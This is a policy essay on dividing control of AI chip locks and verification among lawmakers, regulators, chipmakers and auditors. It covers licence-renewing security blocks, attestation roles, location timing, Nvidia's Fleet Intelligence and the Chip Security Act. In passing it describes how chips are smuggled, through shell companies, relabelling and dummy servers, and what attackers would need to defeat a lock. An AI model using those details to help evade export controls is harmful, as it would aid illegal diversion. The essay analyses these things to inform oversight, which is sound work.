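# Dividing control of AI chips among lawmakers, regulators, chipmakers and auditors

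## The jobs in an AI chip control system

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. Developers of the largest models link tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips together in data centers. The chips are an attractive point of control for governments because very few companies make them and nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a file. Nvidia, an American firm, dominates their design, and TSMC, a Taiwanese one, dominates their fabrication. The United States already restricts exports of the most powerful chips, but O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point to evidence of large-scale diversion to countries under export controls. They also survey ways to build controls into the hardware. A chip could report its identity, its location and the software it runs. It could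 also stop working unless someone with the right key keeps renewing its permission.

An AI chip control system consists of the law, the rules drawn from it, the keys, the servers that answer the chip's requests, and the people who check the reports and act on them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of proposed international AI agreements, distinguishes the rules that the parties commit to, the institution that enforces those rules and settles disputes, and the technical mechanisms that verify compliance, but it analyzes only the mechanisms. The institution is harder to specify, because a single body that wrote the rules, issued the permissions and checked the reports would in effect own the chips. Dividing those jobs requires knowing what they are, which takes some understanding of how the technology works.

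### Signatures, firmware and roots of trust

Nearly everything here depends on digital signatures. A digital signature is a number attached to a message that only the holder of a secret key could have computed, but that anyone can check with a matching public key. The signer generates both keys, and the secret one is called the signing key or private key. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a chip lock that uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA). In ECDSA, the signing key is a large number *d* and the public key is a point *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a published point on a curve and *dG* means *G* added to itself *d* times under the curve's rule for adding points. Computing *Q* from *d* is quick. Nobody knows a practical way to compute *d* from *Q* with ordinary computers, though a large quantum computer might be able to.

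To sign a message, the signer computes its hash *h* (a number that serves as a fingerprint of the message) and picks a fresh random number *k*. The signer then computes *r*, the horizontal coordinate of the point *kG*, and *s* = (*h* + *rd*)/*k*, with all arithmetic modulo the number of points that *G* generates. The checker, who has *h*, *r*, *s* and *Q* but not the secret *d*, computes the point (*h*/*s*)*G* + (*r*/*s*)*Q*. Because *Q* = *dG*, that point equals ((*h* + *rd*)/*s*)*G*, which is *kG*, so its horizontal coordinate must be *r*.

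A chip can therefore check signatures while holding only the public key, and an attacker who takes the chip apart finds no key that could forge a signature. But a valid signature proves only that someone used the signing key, not that they had legal authority, had read what they signed, or had not stolen the key. Whoever holds the signing key can issue anything the chip accepts, and the law constrains them only through rules about who may hold the key.

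Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip's processor, manages its power and memory, and loads everything else. On chips that already have some security hardware, adding a license check to the firmware is the fastest option, and Petrie had earlier proposed it. He turned to dedicated circuits because a sophisticated physical attack may need to defeat only one point in a firmware-based lock. Manufacturers also issue firmware updates under their own signatures, and an update can rewrite the license check.

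Some part of the chip has to verify the firmware, and something else would have to verify that part, until the chain ends at a part that nothing else on the chip checks. This is the root of trust, which is fixed at manufacture and on which all later security checks depend. NIST's *roots of trust*, an entry in the American standards agency's glossary, describes such components as inherently trusted and concludes that they must be secure by design. AKIT's *root of trust* entry, in an Estonian dictionary of information security, gives the wording of the international standards, which is that the component must always behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". The National Academies' *Appendix D* (2025), a glossary, adds that the component measures the software and firmware and holds the long-term secrets that let the system report on itself. Anyone who relies on the root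 of trust therefore has to trust whoever designed and built it, because no later check by the chip can replace that trust.

### Two meanings of "license"

Writers on this subject use "license" for two different things. An export license is a government's legal permission to ship a controlled chip to a named destination and user. An exporter who ships without one breaks the law, but officials may find out months later, or never. An operating license is a digitally signed message without which a chip will not run some or all work. It usually expires after a set time, so the chip needs regular renewals. O'Gara and colleagues call this arrangement "offline licensing" and say governments might adopt it if the risks came to warrant it, or when they deal with less trusted buyers.

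A smuggled chip has no valid export license but will run as long as its holder can get operating licenses for it, while a legally exported chip in its buyer's data center can stand idle because an operating license failed to arrive. Much of the technology's appeal is that it could tie the two licenses together, so that a chip that leaves its permitted destination loses its permission to run. This requires a way to detect that the chip has left. Location verification does this roughly, usually by timing the chip's replies to servers at known places. Because signals travel at a limited speed, a quick reply means the chip is nearby. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could even spare third countries from export controls, since the seller could find a diverted chip and deactivate it. They also warn that carelessly built mechanisms of this kind would give governments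 a new means of surveillance, and they note that companies have trade secrets to protect.

### One turn of the operating-license cycle

Petrie proposes a detailed design for this cycle. Thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, would be scattered across each AI chip. Each block would act independently and perform a simple task that the chip needs for its ordinary work. His minimal example is a switch that reads the first bit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left for a 0 and right for a 1. Without permission, the switch would stop working, and the chip would produce wrong results or none at all.

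One turn of the cycle goes like this:

1. The chip powers on. The usage allowance in every block starts at zero.
2. Each block generates a nonce, which is a random number for a single use. It is 128 bits long and comes from a ring oscillator, a small loop of logic gates that serves as a source of randomness.
3. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks and exports them. Someone, most likely the chip's owner, passes them to the authorizer, the party that holds the signing key.
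4. If the authorizer approves, it signs. The signed reply is the operating license, and it is good for that nonce only.
5. The license travels back to the block, which checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits.
6. If the signature is valid, the allowance rises by a set amount. It then falls by one with each operation that the block lets through, and at zero the block halts the logic it controls.

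The nonce prevents replay. Without it, an owner could record one valid license and feed it to the chip forever. Petrie puts the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches any previously licensed one at about 10⁻²⁵, on the assumption of a million chips with a thousand blocks each, two licenses per block per day, and five years of use. (He gives the number of past licenses as 36 trillion. Multiplying out his assumptions yields about 3.65 trillion, so the chance is ten times smaller still.)

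Petrie's design uses what engineers call a deadman's switch, meaning that a chip runs only while it keeps receiving fresh permission. It doesn't rely on an off signal because nobody can reliably send a command to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. An authorizer stops a chip by withholding permission. Permission also stops arriving when the authorizer's servers crash or it loses its keys, and the chip cannot distinguish these failures from a deliberate stop.

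Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, because a compact ECDSA circuit takes roughly 9,000 logic gates at four transistors each and the rest of the block adds little. Ten thousand blocks would use about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. With this redundancy, an attacker has to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the ordinary logic beside them. Petrie mainly considers an attacker running a secret, non-state, billion-dollar project to unlock more than 10,000 chips. He treats a state that may have helped design or manufacture the chip as a more ambitious case.

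The public key is part of the chip's permanent wiring, because a key written in after manufacture could be misconfigured, by accident or on purpose. The authorizer is therefore chosen when the chip is made. If a legislature later gives the authorizer's job to another agency, that agency must take over the old signing key, unless the designers wired in a spare public key.

The other feature is the type of cryptography. Petrie recommends including some blocks that don't use ECDSA, in case someone breaks it. One variant uses a 256-bit secret shared by the chip and the authorizer. Another uses no cryptography at all. The block stores 10,000 secret bits, and the nonce determines which 50 of them each license must reveal. After a hundred licenses, an attacker who had recorded them all would know up to half the bits. The attacker would still have to guess about 25 bits per license, which would take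 about a year at one guess a second. Both variants hold up well against a mathematical breakthrough, but they change the division of labor. The factory never needs to know the signing key for a public-key block, whereas whoever writes a shared secret into a chip knows it, at least briefly, and a factory that kept a copy could issue its own licenses.

Petrie says in a footnote that who the authorizer should be is out of scope, though he names two candidates, domestic regulators and the member countries of an international agreement. That is a reasonable limit for an engineering paper, but it means the design covers only how an authorizer controls a chip. In discussing stolen keys, he adds that several independent parties might have to cooperate before a license is issued, which is the idea behind a threshold signature (one that needs at least *k* of *n* holders of key shares).

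### One attestation check

The license cycle determines whether a chip may run, but it gives the authorizer almost no information about the chip. For that, the authorizer needs attestation, a signed report from the chip about its identity, firmware or state. The usual vocabulary comes from *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind most internet protocols, issued in January 2023. Its formal status is informational, though people often call it a standard. It defines roles and messages and leaves data formats and protocols to other documents.

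Suppose a regulator will renew operating licenses only for chips that run approved firmware. The chip is the attester. As it starts up, code in its read-only memory measures the next piece of software before that piece runs, usually by taking its hash. Each piece then measures the next in the same way, so no layer measures itself. The chip signs the collected measurements with a key that the manufacturer arranged for it to have. This signed bundle is called evidence.

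Evidence goes to the verifier, which checks it and declares it good or bad. The verifier needs three things from others. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that chips of this kind can measure and sign properly, often with a certificate for the chip's key. A reference value provider, also typically the manufacturer, supplies the reference values, a list of known-good firmware measurements. The verifier owner, usually an administrator, writes the appraisal policy, which sets how the verifier should treat cases such as a chip whose firmware is one version out of date.

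The verifier then issues an attestation result for the relying party to use. In this example the relying party is the license issuer, which applies its own policy before it signs anything. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for the result to reach the relying party. In the "passport" model, the chip sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a result back, and presents that result wherever it needs to. In the "background-check" model, the chip gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. The difference matters to the chip's owner because evidence can contain sensitive information about the system, and in the background-check model the relying party may see it too.

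The license issuer could check the evidence itself, and Birkholz and colleagues allow for this. But reading evidence properly takes detailed knowledge of each device, and the summary of one early 2026 draft, listed in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, treats it as unrealistic to expect this of every relying party. A regulator with a few dozen staff would probably rely on somebody else's verifier, storing the verifier's public key and accepting results signed with the matching private key. A more cautious regulator could first require the verifier to attest to its own state.

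These roles do not have to belong to separate organizations. Birkholz and colleagues write that "the combination of roles and entities can be arbitrary", and one company may endorse the chip, supply the reference values, write the appraisal policy and run the verifier. The messages and signatures would be the same either way, so an outsider who looked only at the protocol could not tell that a single firm filled most of the roles.

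### From statute to enforcement

An AI chip control system involves about eight jobs, spanning the law, the license cycle, the attestation check and enforcement.

Lawmakers **set the limits** by deciding which chips the system covers, which users and places may not have them, and what powers the authorities get. Someone then has to **write the policy**, turning those limits into rules precise enough for a machine. For example, if a statute forbids sales to military users of a certain country, a server still needs a list of customers, a list of permitted locations, a number of days for each license, and an instruction for when a location check gives no answer. Whoever writes the policy has to make choices on each of these that the statute left open. Someone also has to **sign the policy**, so that the servers can tell the authorized version from a forgery or a draft. The key that signs the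 policy should not be the one that signs operating licenses, because its holder could then write rules for itself.

The daily work consists of five jobs. Someone must **issue licenses**, which means controlling the key whose signatures the chips accept. Someone must **run the servers** that receive nonces, look up the policy, pass requests to the key and send the replies back. Someone must **vouch for the hardware**, which covers the roles of both endorser and reference value provider. Someone must **check the evidence**, and someone must **act on the result** by ordering an end to a customer's licenses, investigating, imposing fines or seizing the chips.

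The table below compares the jobs by what a holder could do alone, by malice, by mistake or under pressure, while everyone else behaved properly. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sorts security violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification of it, and unauthorized denial of use. Three columns follow that list: learning a user's secrets, passing off false evidence, and disabling a lawful chip. Enabling a forbidden chip has a separate column because the person the lock must stop is often the chip's owner. The entries are inferences from the two procedures above, and they assume that the license issuer requires a good attestation result before it signs and keeps its key in a device that signs without revealing it.

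| Job | Enable a forbidden chip | Disable a lawful chip | Pass off false evidence as good | Learn a user's secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the limits | Only by changing the law, which makes the chip lawful | Only by changing the law | No | Only by requiring disclosure |
| Write the policy | Only if the signer approves a bad rule | Only if the signer approves a bad rule | Yes, if the same party writes the verifier's appraisal policy | Partly, by demanding more detailed reports |
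| Sign the policy | Yes, by signing rules that nobody entitled wrote | Yes, in the same way, or by letting the policy lapse | No | No |
| Issue licenses | Yes, directly | Yes, by withholding a license | No need: it can ignore the evidence | Little: which chips ask, and how often |
| Run the servers | Yes, if the key device signs whatever the servers send it | Yes, by dropping requests | No, if the verifier signs its results | Partly: customers, addresses, times of use |
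| Vouch for the hardware | Yes, by endorsing an altered chip or listing altered firmware as good | Yes, by withdrawing an endorsement or a reference value | Yes | Yes, if it lists firmware that leaks data |
| Check the evidence | Yes, by passing a chip that should fail | Yes, by failing a chip that should pass | Yes | Partly: whatever the evidence contains |
| Act on the result | Yes, by leaving a known violator's licenses in force | Yes, by ordering a stop or seizing the chip | No, but it can disregard bad results | Partly, through inspections |

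Discussions of chip locks focus mostly on the signing key for operating licenses, and whoever controls that key does have the most direct power. But the voucher and the verifier can each get a license issued without the key, because an honest issuer will sign for any chip that arrives with a good report. Guarding the key alone would therefore leave those two routes open. The server operator's power depends on whether the device holding the key checks requests against the signed policy. If the device refuses requests outside the policy, the operator can do little more than obstruct licensing. If it signs whatever it receives, whoever runs the servers can also issue licenses.

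Every job from signing the policy downward has an unconditional "yes" in the column for disabling a lawful chip. That includes the server operator, who can enable a forbidden chip only if the key device signs whatever it receives, but can always disable a lawful one by dropping its requests. This is because the deadman's switch requires a license that arrives only if each party along the way does its part, so any one of them can stop it. The design follows a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend, called fail-safe defaults, in which a system starts from no access and grants it on stated grounds. They argued that a mistake in such a system tends to end in a refusal, which is safe and quickly noticed. That is right for a confidential file, but a hospital or a bank whose computing depends on the chips still suffers a loss when everybody notices the refusal. Every new party whose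 consent the cycle requires is one more party able to cause that loss.

The last column is weaker than the others because, in Petrie's cycle, the authorizer signs a random number and never sees the work. One of Petrie's security goals is to prevent secret data leaks through the blocks, and he concedes that even the roughly ten kilobytes of nonces a chip must export may worry the owners of data centers cut off from outside networks. He also mentions a possible extension in which a license would cover only particular models or approved workloads. The authorizer would then have to know much more about what its users do, and "little" would no longer be accurate in its row.

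### Separation of duties

Computer security's remedy for a table like this one is separation of duties, the rule that no person or body can complete a sensitive action alone. NIST's glossary entry *SoD* gives the example that whoever authorizes a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. An organization can set the division in advance, by making certain roles mutually exclusive, or apply it at the moment of action, as in the two-person rule.

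Saltzer and Schroeder called their version "separation of privilege" and credited Roger Needham, a British computer scientist, with pointing out in 1973 that it was relevant to computers. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people or organizations can keep the keys in different places. Once the keys are separated, they wrote, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. Their examples, in which two parties consent to the same act, were a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only when two people both give the correct command.

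David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney drew on bookkeeping in their 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Military and Commercial Data Security Policy*. They argued that businesses worry less about leaks than about fraud and error, which they guard against by dividing the steps of a transaction among different people. One employee authorizes a purchase, another records that the goods came in, and another approves payment. An employee who did all three could pay an invented supplier for goods that never existed. Clark and Wilson added a rule that the person who certifies a procedure as sound should not carry it out. Their argument led to a workshop in October 1987, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

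Both forms could be used for AI chips. Two or more bodies could hold shares of the signing key and jointly consent to each license, like the officers at the missile console. Or one body could write the policy, another issue licenses under it and a third check the chips, like the clerks in the purchasing department. The American government's catalog of security controls, as reproduced on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* page, includes a requirement that closely matches the second arrangement, which is that staff who administer access not also administer audit. Under that rule, the license issuer should not run the verifier that shows whether it licensed the right chips.

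The same text describes the aim as reducing the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". Separation of duties guards against a thief who has only one key, an official who gives in to a bribe or a threat, and a clerk whose honest mistake is caught by the next clerk. It does little against two parties who agree to cheat, or who both answer to someone who can order them to. Saltzer and Schroeder also attach a condition, which is that the two keys do their work "once the mechanism is locked". A bank customer can assume that the locksmith has finished working on the lock. But the company that designs an AI chip keeps supplying its firmware for years after the sale, and dividing the keys among other parties does not by itself take that power away.

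## The chipmaker runs the checks and nobody holds an off-switch

The simplest arrangement is for the chipmaker, which already supplies the firmware, to run the checks as well. This is close to present American practice. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). On this view, Congress and the Commerce Department decide which chips may go where. The company screens its buyers and builds and runs the tools that report where its chips are. If a chip turns up in the wrong country, officials can investigate and prosecute, but nobody can turn the chip off.

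Under this arrangement, the export license is the only license, so nobody signs a machine-readable policy, holds a licensing key or runs servers that give chips permission to work. This also removes most of the ways to disable a lawful chip. The chipmaker still has to vouch for the hardware, and the government still has to act on what the checks find, so the dispute is mainly about who checks the evidence.

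### The case against an off-switch

Nvidia published its objection to off-switches in 2025, after Chinese authorities questioned the security of its processors. According to *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, the company denied that its chips contained kill switches or encrypted backdoors and argued that both are bad ideas. A kill switch lets an outsider disable a chip, and a backdoor is a hidden way into it.

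The security argument is that a mechanism built for one party can end up being used by another. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that American and allied buyers would use the same chips as everybody else. An attacker who found a flaw in a mechanism meant for exports might use it to locate or shut down chips in government, military and infrastructure systems.

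Petrie's chip lock would weaken part of this argument, because it has no stop command for an attacker to send, and a thief with the signing key could enable chips but not disable them. But an attacker who kept the authorizer's servers offline until the licenses ran out would stop every chip that depended on them. A failure at the authorizer could affect every chip of a given design, rather than only the customers of one data center. Nvidia's objection is strong here, even if the authorizer is honest and competent.

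Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object. According to Transformer, the company sees backdoors and chip tracking as the same problem because overseas customers may stop trusting its products over either one. Foreign governments that distrust American chips could buy from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, although its chips were far behind in quality and scale when the article appeared. This argument depends on what customers believe, so it could count against a harmless tracking tool as much as against a dangerous switch. The security argument is narrower because, as Transformer notes, checking a chip's location by timing its replies requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor.

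Without an off-switch, a smuggled chip keeps working. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, told the publication Transformer how the smuggling usually works. A shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then vanishes, so there may be nobody left to fine by the time anyone notices. A system without an off-switch therefore has to detect diversion early, while the people responsible can still be caught and before the next shipment leaves.

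### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced its tool for this, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's Italian news report *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The customer installs a small open-source program, called an agent, on its servers. The agent sends telemetry, or routine hardware readings, to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Its access is read-only, so the agent as described can report on a chip but can't stop it.

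Fleet Intelligence works with Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It adds attestation of components and their configuration for the two newer generations, but not for Hopper, which includes the H100. This seems to be a limit of the product rather than the chip, because Transformer mentions a successful demonstration of location checks on H100s that relied on the chip proving its identity.

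EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses server telemetry and communication delays to check whether a chip is at its authorized site. Nvidia has not said exactly how it will verify locations during government audits. The agent's code is open, so a customer can see what data leaves its servers, but a regulator who relies on the result has to trust Nvidia's interpretation of that data.

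On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang's testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are firms that specialize in renting out AI computing, to use the tool. The tool is free, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. When the Commerce Department audits a provider, the tool will show which chips the provider has and where they are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also said it would visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips were still there.

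Reports of the announcement differ on who presents the results to the auditors. TecnoAndroid describes customers proving where their equipment is, while TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* describes Nvidia verifying the location during the government's inspections. In both accounts, the data reaches Nvidia's service first. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar found no stated procedure or penalty for a provider that fails to comply.

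Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center chips. The largest AI developers link about that many in a single cluster. As TecnoAndroid observes, the number shows how widely the tool is used, not how well it catches diversion. A better measure would be the share of exported chips that report regularly, together with the number of missing chips the tool found before anyone else did. The tool also can't identify who is using a chip remotely, a gap the Commerce Department addressed with a separate rule in November 2026.

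### Timing a chip's reply

The timing method, called delay-based location verification, sets a limit on how far away a chip can be. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message and measures the time *t* until the chip's signed reply arrives. The signal has covered the distance twice and can't outrun light, so the chip can be no farther away than

*d* = *ct*/2,

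where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. Each millisecond of delay therefore allows at most 150 kilometers of distance. Light in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of that speed, so the true distance is usually well below the limit.

Suppose a chip's approved destination is a data center in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server in the same city gets a reply from the chip in 10 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,500 kilometers away, and a reply from there would take nearly 17 milliseconds even in a straight line. The 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shenzhen without revealing which building the chip is in.

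Someone who wants to hide a chip can delay its reply but can't speed it up, so a distant chip can't pass for a near one. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may have moved, the network may be congested, or the server may be too far away to set a useful limit on the chip's distance. If a data center is 100 kilometers from a border, the reply must arrive in well under a millisecond to rule out that the chip is on the other side, which requires a server close by.

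Location checks rely on a reply signed with the chip's key. If smugglers could copy that key, a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. James Petrie told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the processors already contain the key that location checks would need. Satellite positioning can't replace the signed reply, because its signals don't get through data center walls and are easy to fake.

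The costs are modest by the industry's standards. Researchers at IAPS estimated that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million to roll out. They put the need for a worldwide network at 100 to 500 new servers, each costing about $25,000 a year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The H100 demonstration used servers from Google's commercial cloud, so a new network may not be necessary. In 2025, Nvidia and other companies argued through an industry group that chip tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible, but Nvidia's own deployment has considerably weakened that argument.

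Whoever runs the landmark servers takes the measurement. If Nvidia runs them, it is checking its own customers, whereas the Commerce Department or an auditor would provide an outside check. The chips and firmware are the same either way and the engineering is almost identical, so the choice of who runs the servers is for lawmakers and regulators.

### What the Chip Security Act gives to whom

A bill called the Chip Security Act would make part of this practice a legal duty. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsored it in the House, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in the Senate. By December 4, 2026, negotiators had cleared it for the final version of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, with "minimal changes", according to unnamed people who spoke to the reporter Maggie Eastland. The negotiators had not released the final text,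 and Congress still had to pass the defense bill.

The fullest late version is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered to the House's defense bill in June. The amendment shows how the sponsors would divide the work, though the final text may differ.

Under the Act, Congress would apply the duty to advanced data center chips, and computers containing them, when someone exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. Chips inside the United States would be exempt. Companies that only fabricate chips would also be exempt, so the duty would fall on Nvidia, as the designer, and not on TSMC. Congress would also set the goal of reliably verifying whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under an American arms embargo or any other that the Secretary of Commerce adds.

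Commerce would choose nearly everything else. It would report to Congress within 210 days on which mechanisms it planned to require, propose regulations within 270 days, and issue the final rule within a year. It could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. It could also waive the requirements altogether, after 30 days' notice to Congress, if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, conflicted with national security, and left a problem with foreign chips that its other export powers had not solved.

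The amendment lists four kinds of acceptable mechanism:

- **Audits or inventories** at the approved destination, carried out periodically. The text doesn't say who performs them, so this could mean a government inspector, a hired auditor or the exporter's own staff with a clipboard.
- **Company statements** that all the chips are accounted for. The amendment calls these "attestations", but they are a company's word and not a chip's signed report. An American-headquartered company or its subsidiary could make them about chips that it continuously controls, as could another entity that Commerce considers reliable. This is self-certification, although the company must also certify that its control is secure.
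- **Timed pings** from a trusted landmark server. The text doesn't say who runs the server.
- **Other mechanisms** that Commerce finds can demonstrate with significant confidence that no illegal diversion has occurred.

None of the four has to be an outside check, though only the company statement is self-certification by definition. An exporter could satisfy the Act with its own inventory, statement or server if Commerce accepted that. The outside check comes from a separate power, under which Commerce "may" verify an exported chip's ownership and location in whatever way it considers appropriate, and keep a record of where each chip is and who uses it. To maintain that record, it could demand information from anyone involved in designing, manufacturing, selling, securing or distributing the chips.

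Commerce's final rule could also require exporters to report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, including when there is evidence of tampering. The rule would allow a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first.

Under the off-switch clause, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) This is weaker than a ban. The clause doesn't forbid companies to build an off-switch, and a neighboring clause preserves whatever enforcement authority Commerce has under other laws. A future administration that wanted operating licenses would find no support for them in this Act but might look elsewhere.

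### How the bill changed

The original House bill, Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* of May 2025, was shorter and stricter. It gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. It had no clause on kill switches, and even ordered a study of methods to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which presumably includes disabling them.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text, followed two months later. It doubled the deadline to a year, added the list of acceptable mechanisms and introduced the clause on kill switches and geofencing. In August, Huizenga drafted *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) to attach the Act to that year's defense bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's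 legislative tracker, *Chip Security Act*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author claims no legal experience, quotes the Act's main provisions.

| Version | First requirement due | Acceptable mechanisms | What exporters must report | Stronger mechanisms later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | 180 days after enactment | Any that verify location | Credible information about a wrong place, a wrong user or tampering | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate |
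| July 2025 draft | One year | Audits, company statements, timed pings, or others that verify location | The same three events | Commerce must require them |
| March 2026 committee text | One year | Audits, company statements, timed pings, or others | Any failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted | Commerce may require them |
| June 2026 amendment | One year | The same, in line with Commerce's first report to Congress | The same, but only if Commerce decides to require it | Commerce may require them |

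The most important change is in the reporting column. Under the May 2025 bill, a licensed exporter had to report only if it obtained credible information that something was wrong, so an exporter that never looked would have had nothing to report. The committee text instead required a report when the exporter had no information showing that all was well. That is a much better rule when the seller does the checking, because failing to check no longer exempts it from reporting. The June amendment then changed "includes" to "may include", which lets Commerce decide whether to apply the better rule.

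The other changes mostly favored the companies. In July 2025 two industry bodies, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, wrote to the House committee complaining of "burdensome" tracking requirements and asking for a review of technical feasibility before any legislation. The June 2026 amendment begins with such a review, although it would come after enactment. Huizenga credited the administration's technical assistance and industry feedback in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Some of this is ordinary improvement, since a law can't work if it requires a mechanism nobody can deploy in time. But Rehman calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment, which is a long time in this industry.

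The Act's progress since then has had little to do with its content. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed its defense bill in July 2026 by 216 to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran. By November the Senate's version contained the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports to China. The administration had discussed the bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026).

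### A seller that checks its own sales

The main objection to this arrangement is that Nvidia checks its own sales. It earns money from each chip it ships, and it also screens the buyer, vouches for the hardware and runs the service that receives the location data. This is like having one employee do all three jobs in Clark and Wilson's purchasing department. If Nvidia discovers a diversion, it may lose a customer and attract an investigation.

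A chipmaker can fail at these checks without being dishonest. In 2025 Huang said "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer recounts that vendors in Shenzhen were openly selling controlled Nvidia chips at the time, and that a Financial Times investigation had traced a billion dollars' worth into China over three months. In December 2026 he told senators that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling", although he still believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. Perhaps he was sincere both times. A seller that wants to believe its customers is bad at spotting the dishonest ones, and can keep missing them for years.

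Defenders of the arrangement reply that the company is subject to law, audits and penalties. Under the June amendment, any violation of the Act would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, the main American export control statute, which carries civil and criminal penalties. Prosecutors already use the existing law. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Nvidia has a great deal to lose from a false report because of its revenue and its dependence on export licenses.

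This reply is convincing about Nvidia's deliberate lies but less so about everything else. A fine won't deter a shell company that plans to disappear. Penalties also work only if somebody discovers the violation, and audits are easier to fool than they sound. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece in favor of the bill, describes defendants who allegedly staged dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels between machines. An inspector who counts boxes and reads labels could miss that, but a signed reply from each chip would expose it because a dummy has no key to sign with. Rehman adds that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, not surprise ones, so a dishonest customer could prepare.

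The government would also have few people to discover violations. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would require ten more full-time employees at Commerce's export control bureau, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would finalize the regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and write the reports to Congress. The estimate doesn't mention landmark servers. With so many duties, ten people would have to rely heavily on what exporters told them, so the penalties would depend on information from the companies that might have to pay them.

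Enforcement also depends on whether the administration in office wants it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warned in the Transformer article that location checks make sense only while the government cares about restricting China's access to chips. The Act's "may" clauses and its waiver would let an administration that no longer cared do very little without repealing the Act.

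Commerce could fix much of this without an off-switch. It could run its own landmark servers, or hire someone to run them, and choose when to ping each chip and when to visit. The chips' replies would go straight to a party that earns nothing from selling them. Nvidia would still vouch for the keys and supply the firmware that produces the replies, but it would no longer be the only one reading them.

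## A regulator signs, the chipmaker operates and an auditor checks

If the Commerce Department ran its own landmark servers, it could take over other jobs too. The simplest public alternative to self-checking is for one agency to write the policy, issue the operating licenses and check the evidence the chips send back. Nvidia would still design the chips and vouch for them, but the chips would need the agency's signature to keep running.

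*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a security module that would block any chip without up-to-date firmware and a current operating license. The license key would come periodically from "the manufacturer (or a regulator)". The report's summary gives several government bodies specific roles in developing the technology, but it doesn't settle whether the manufacturer or a regulator would issue the keys.

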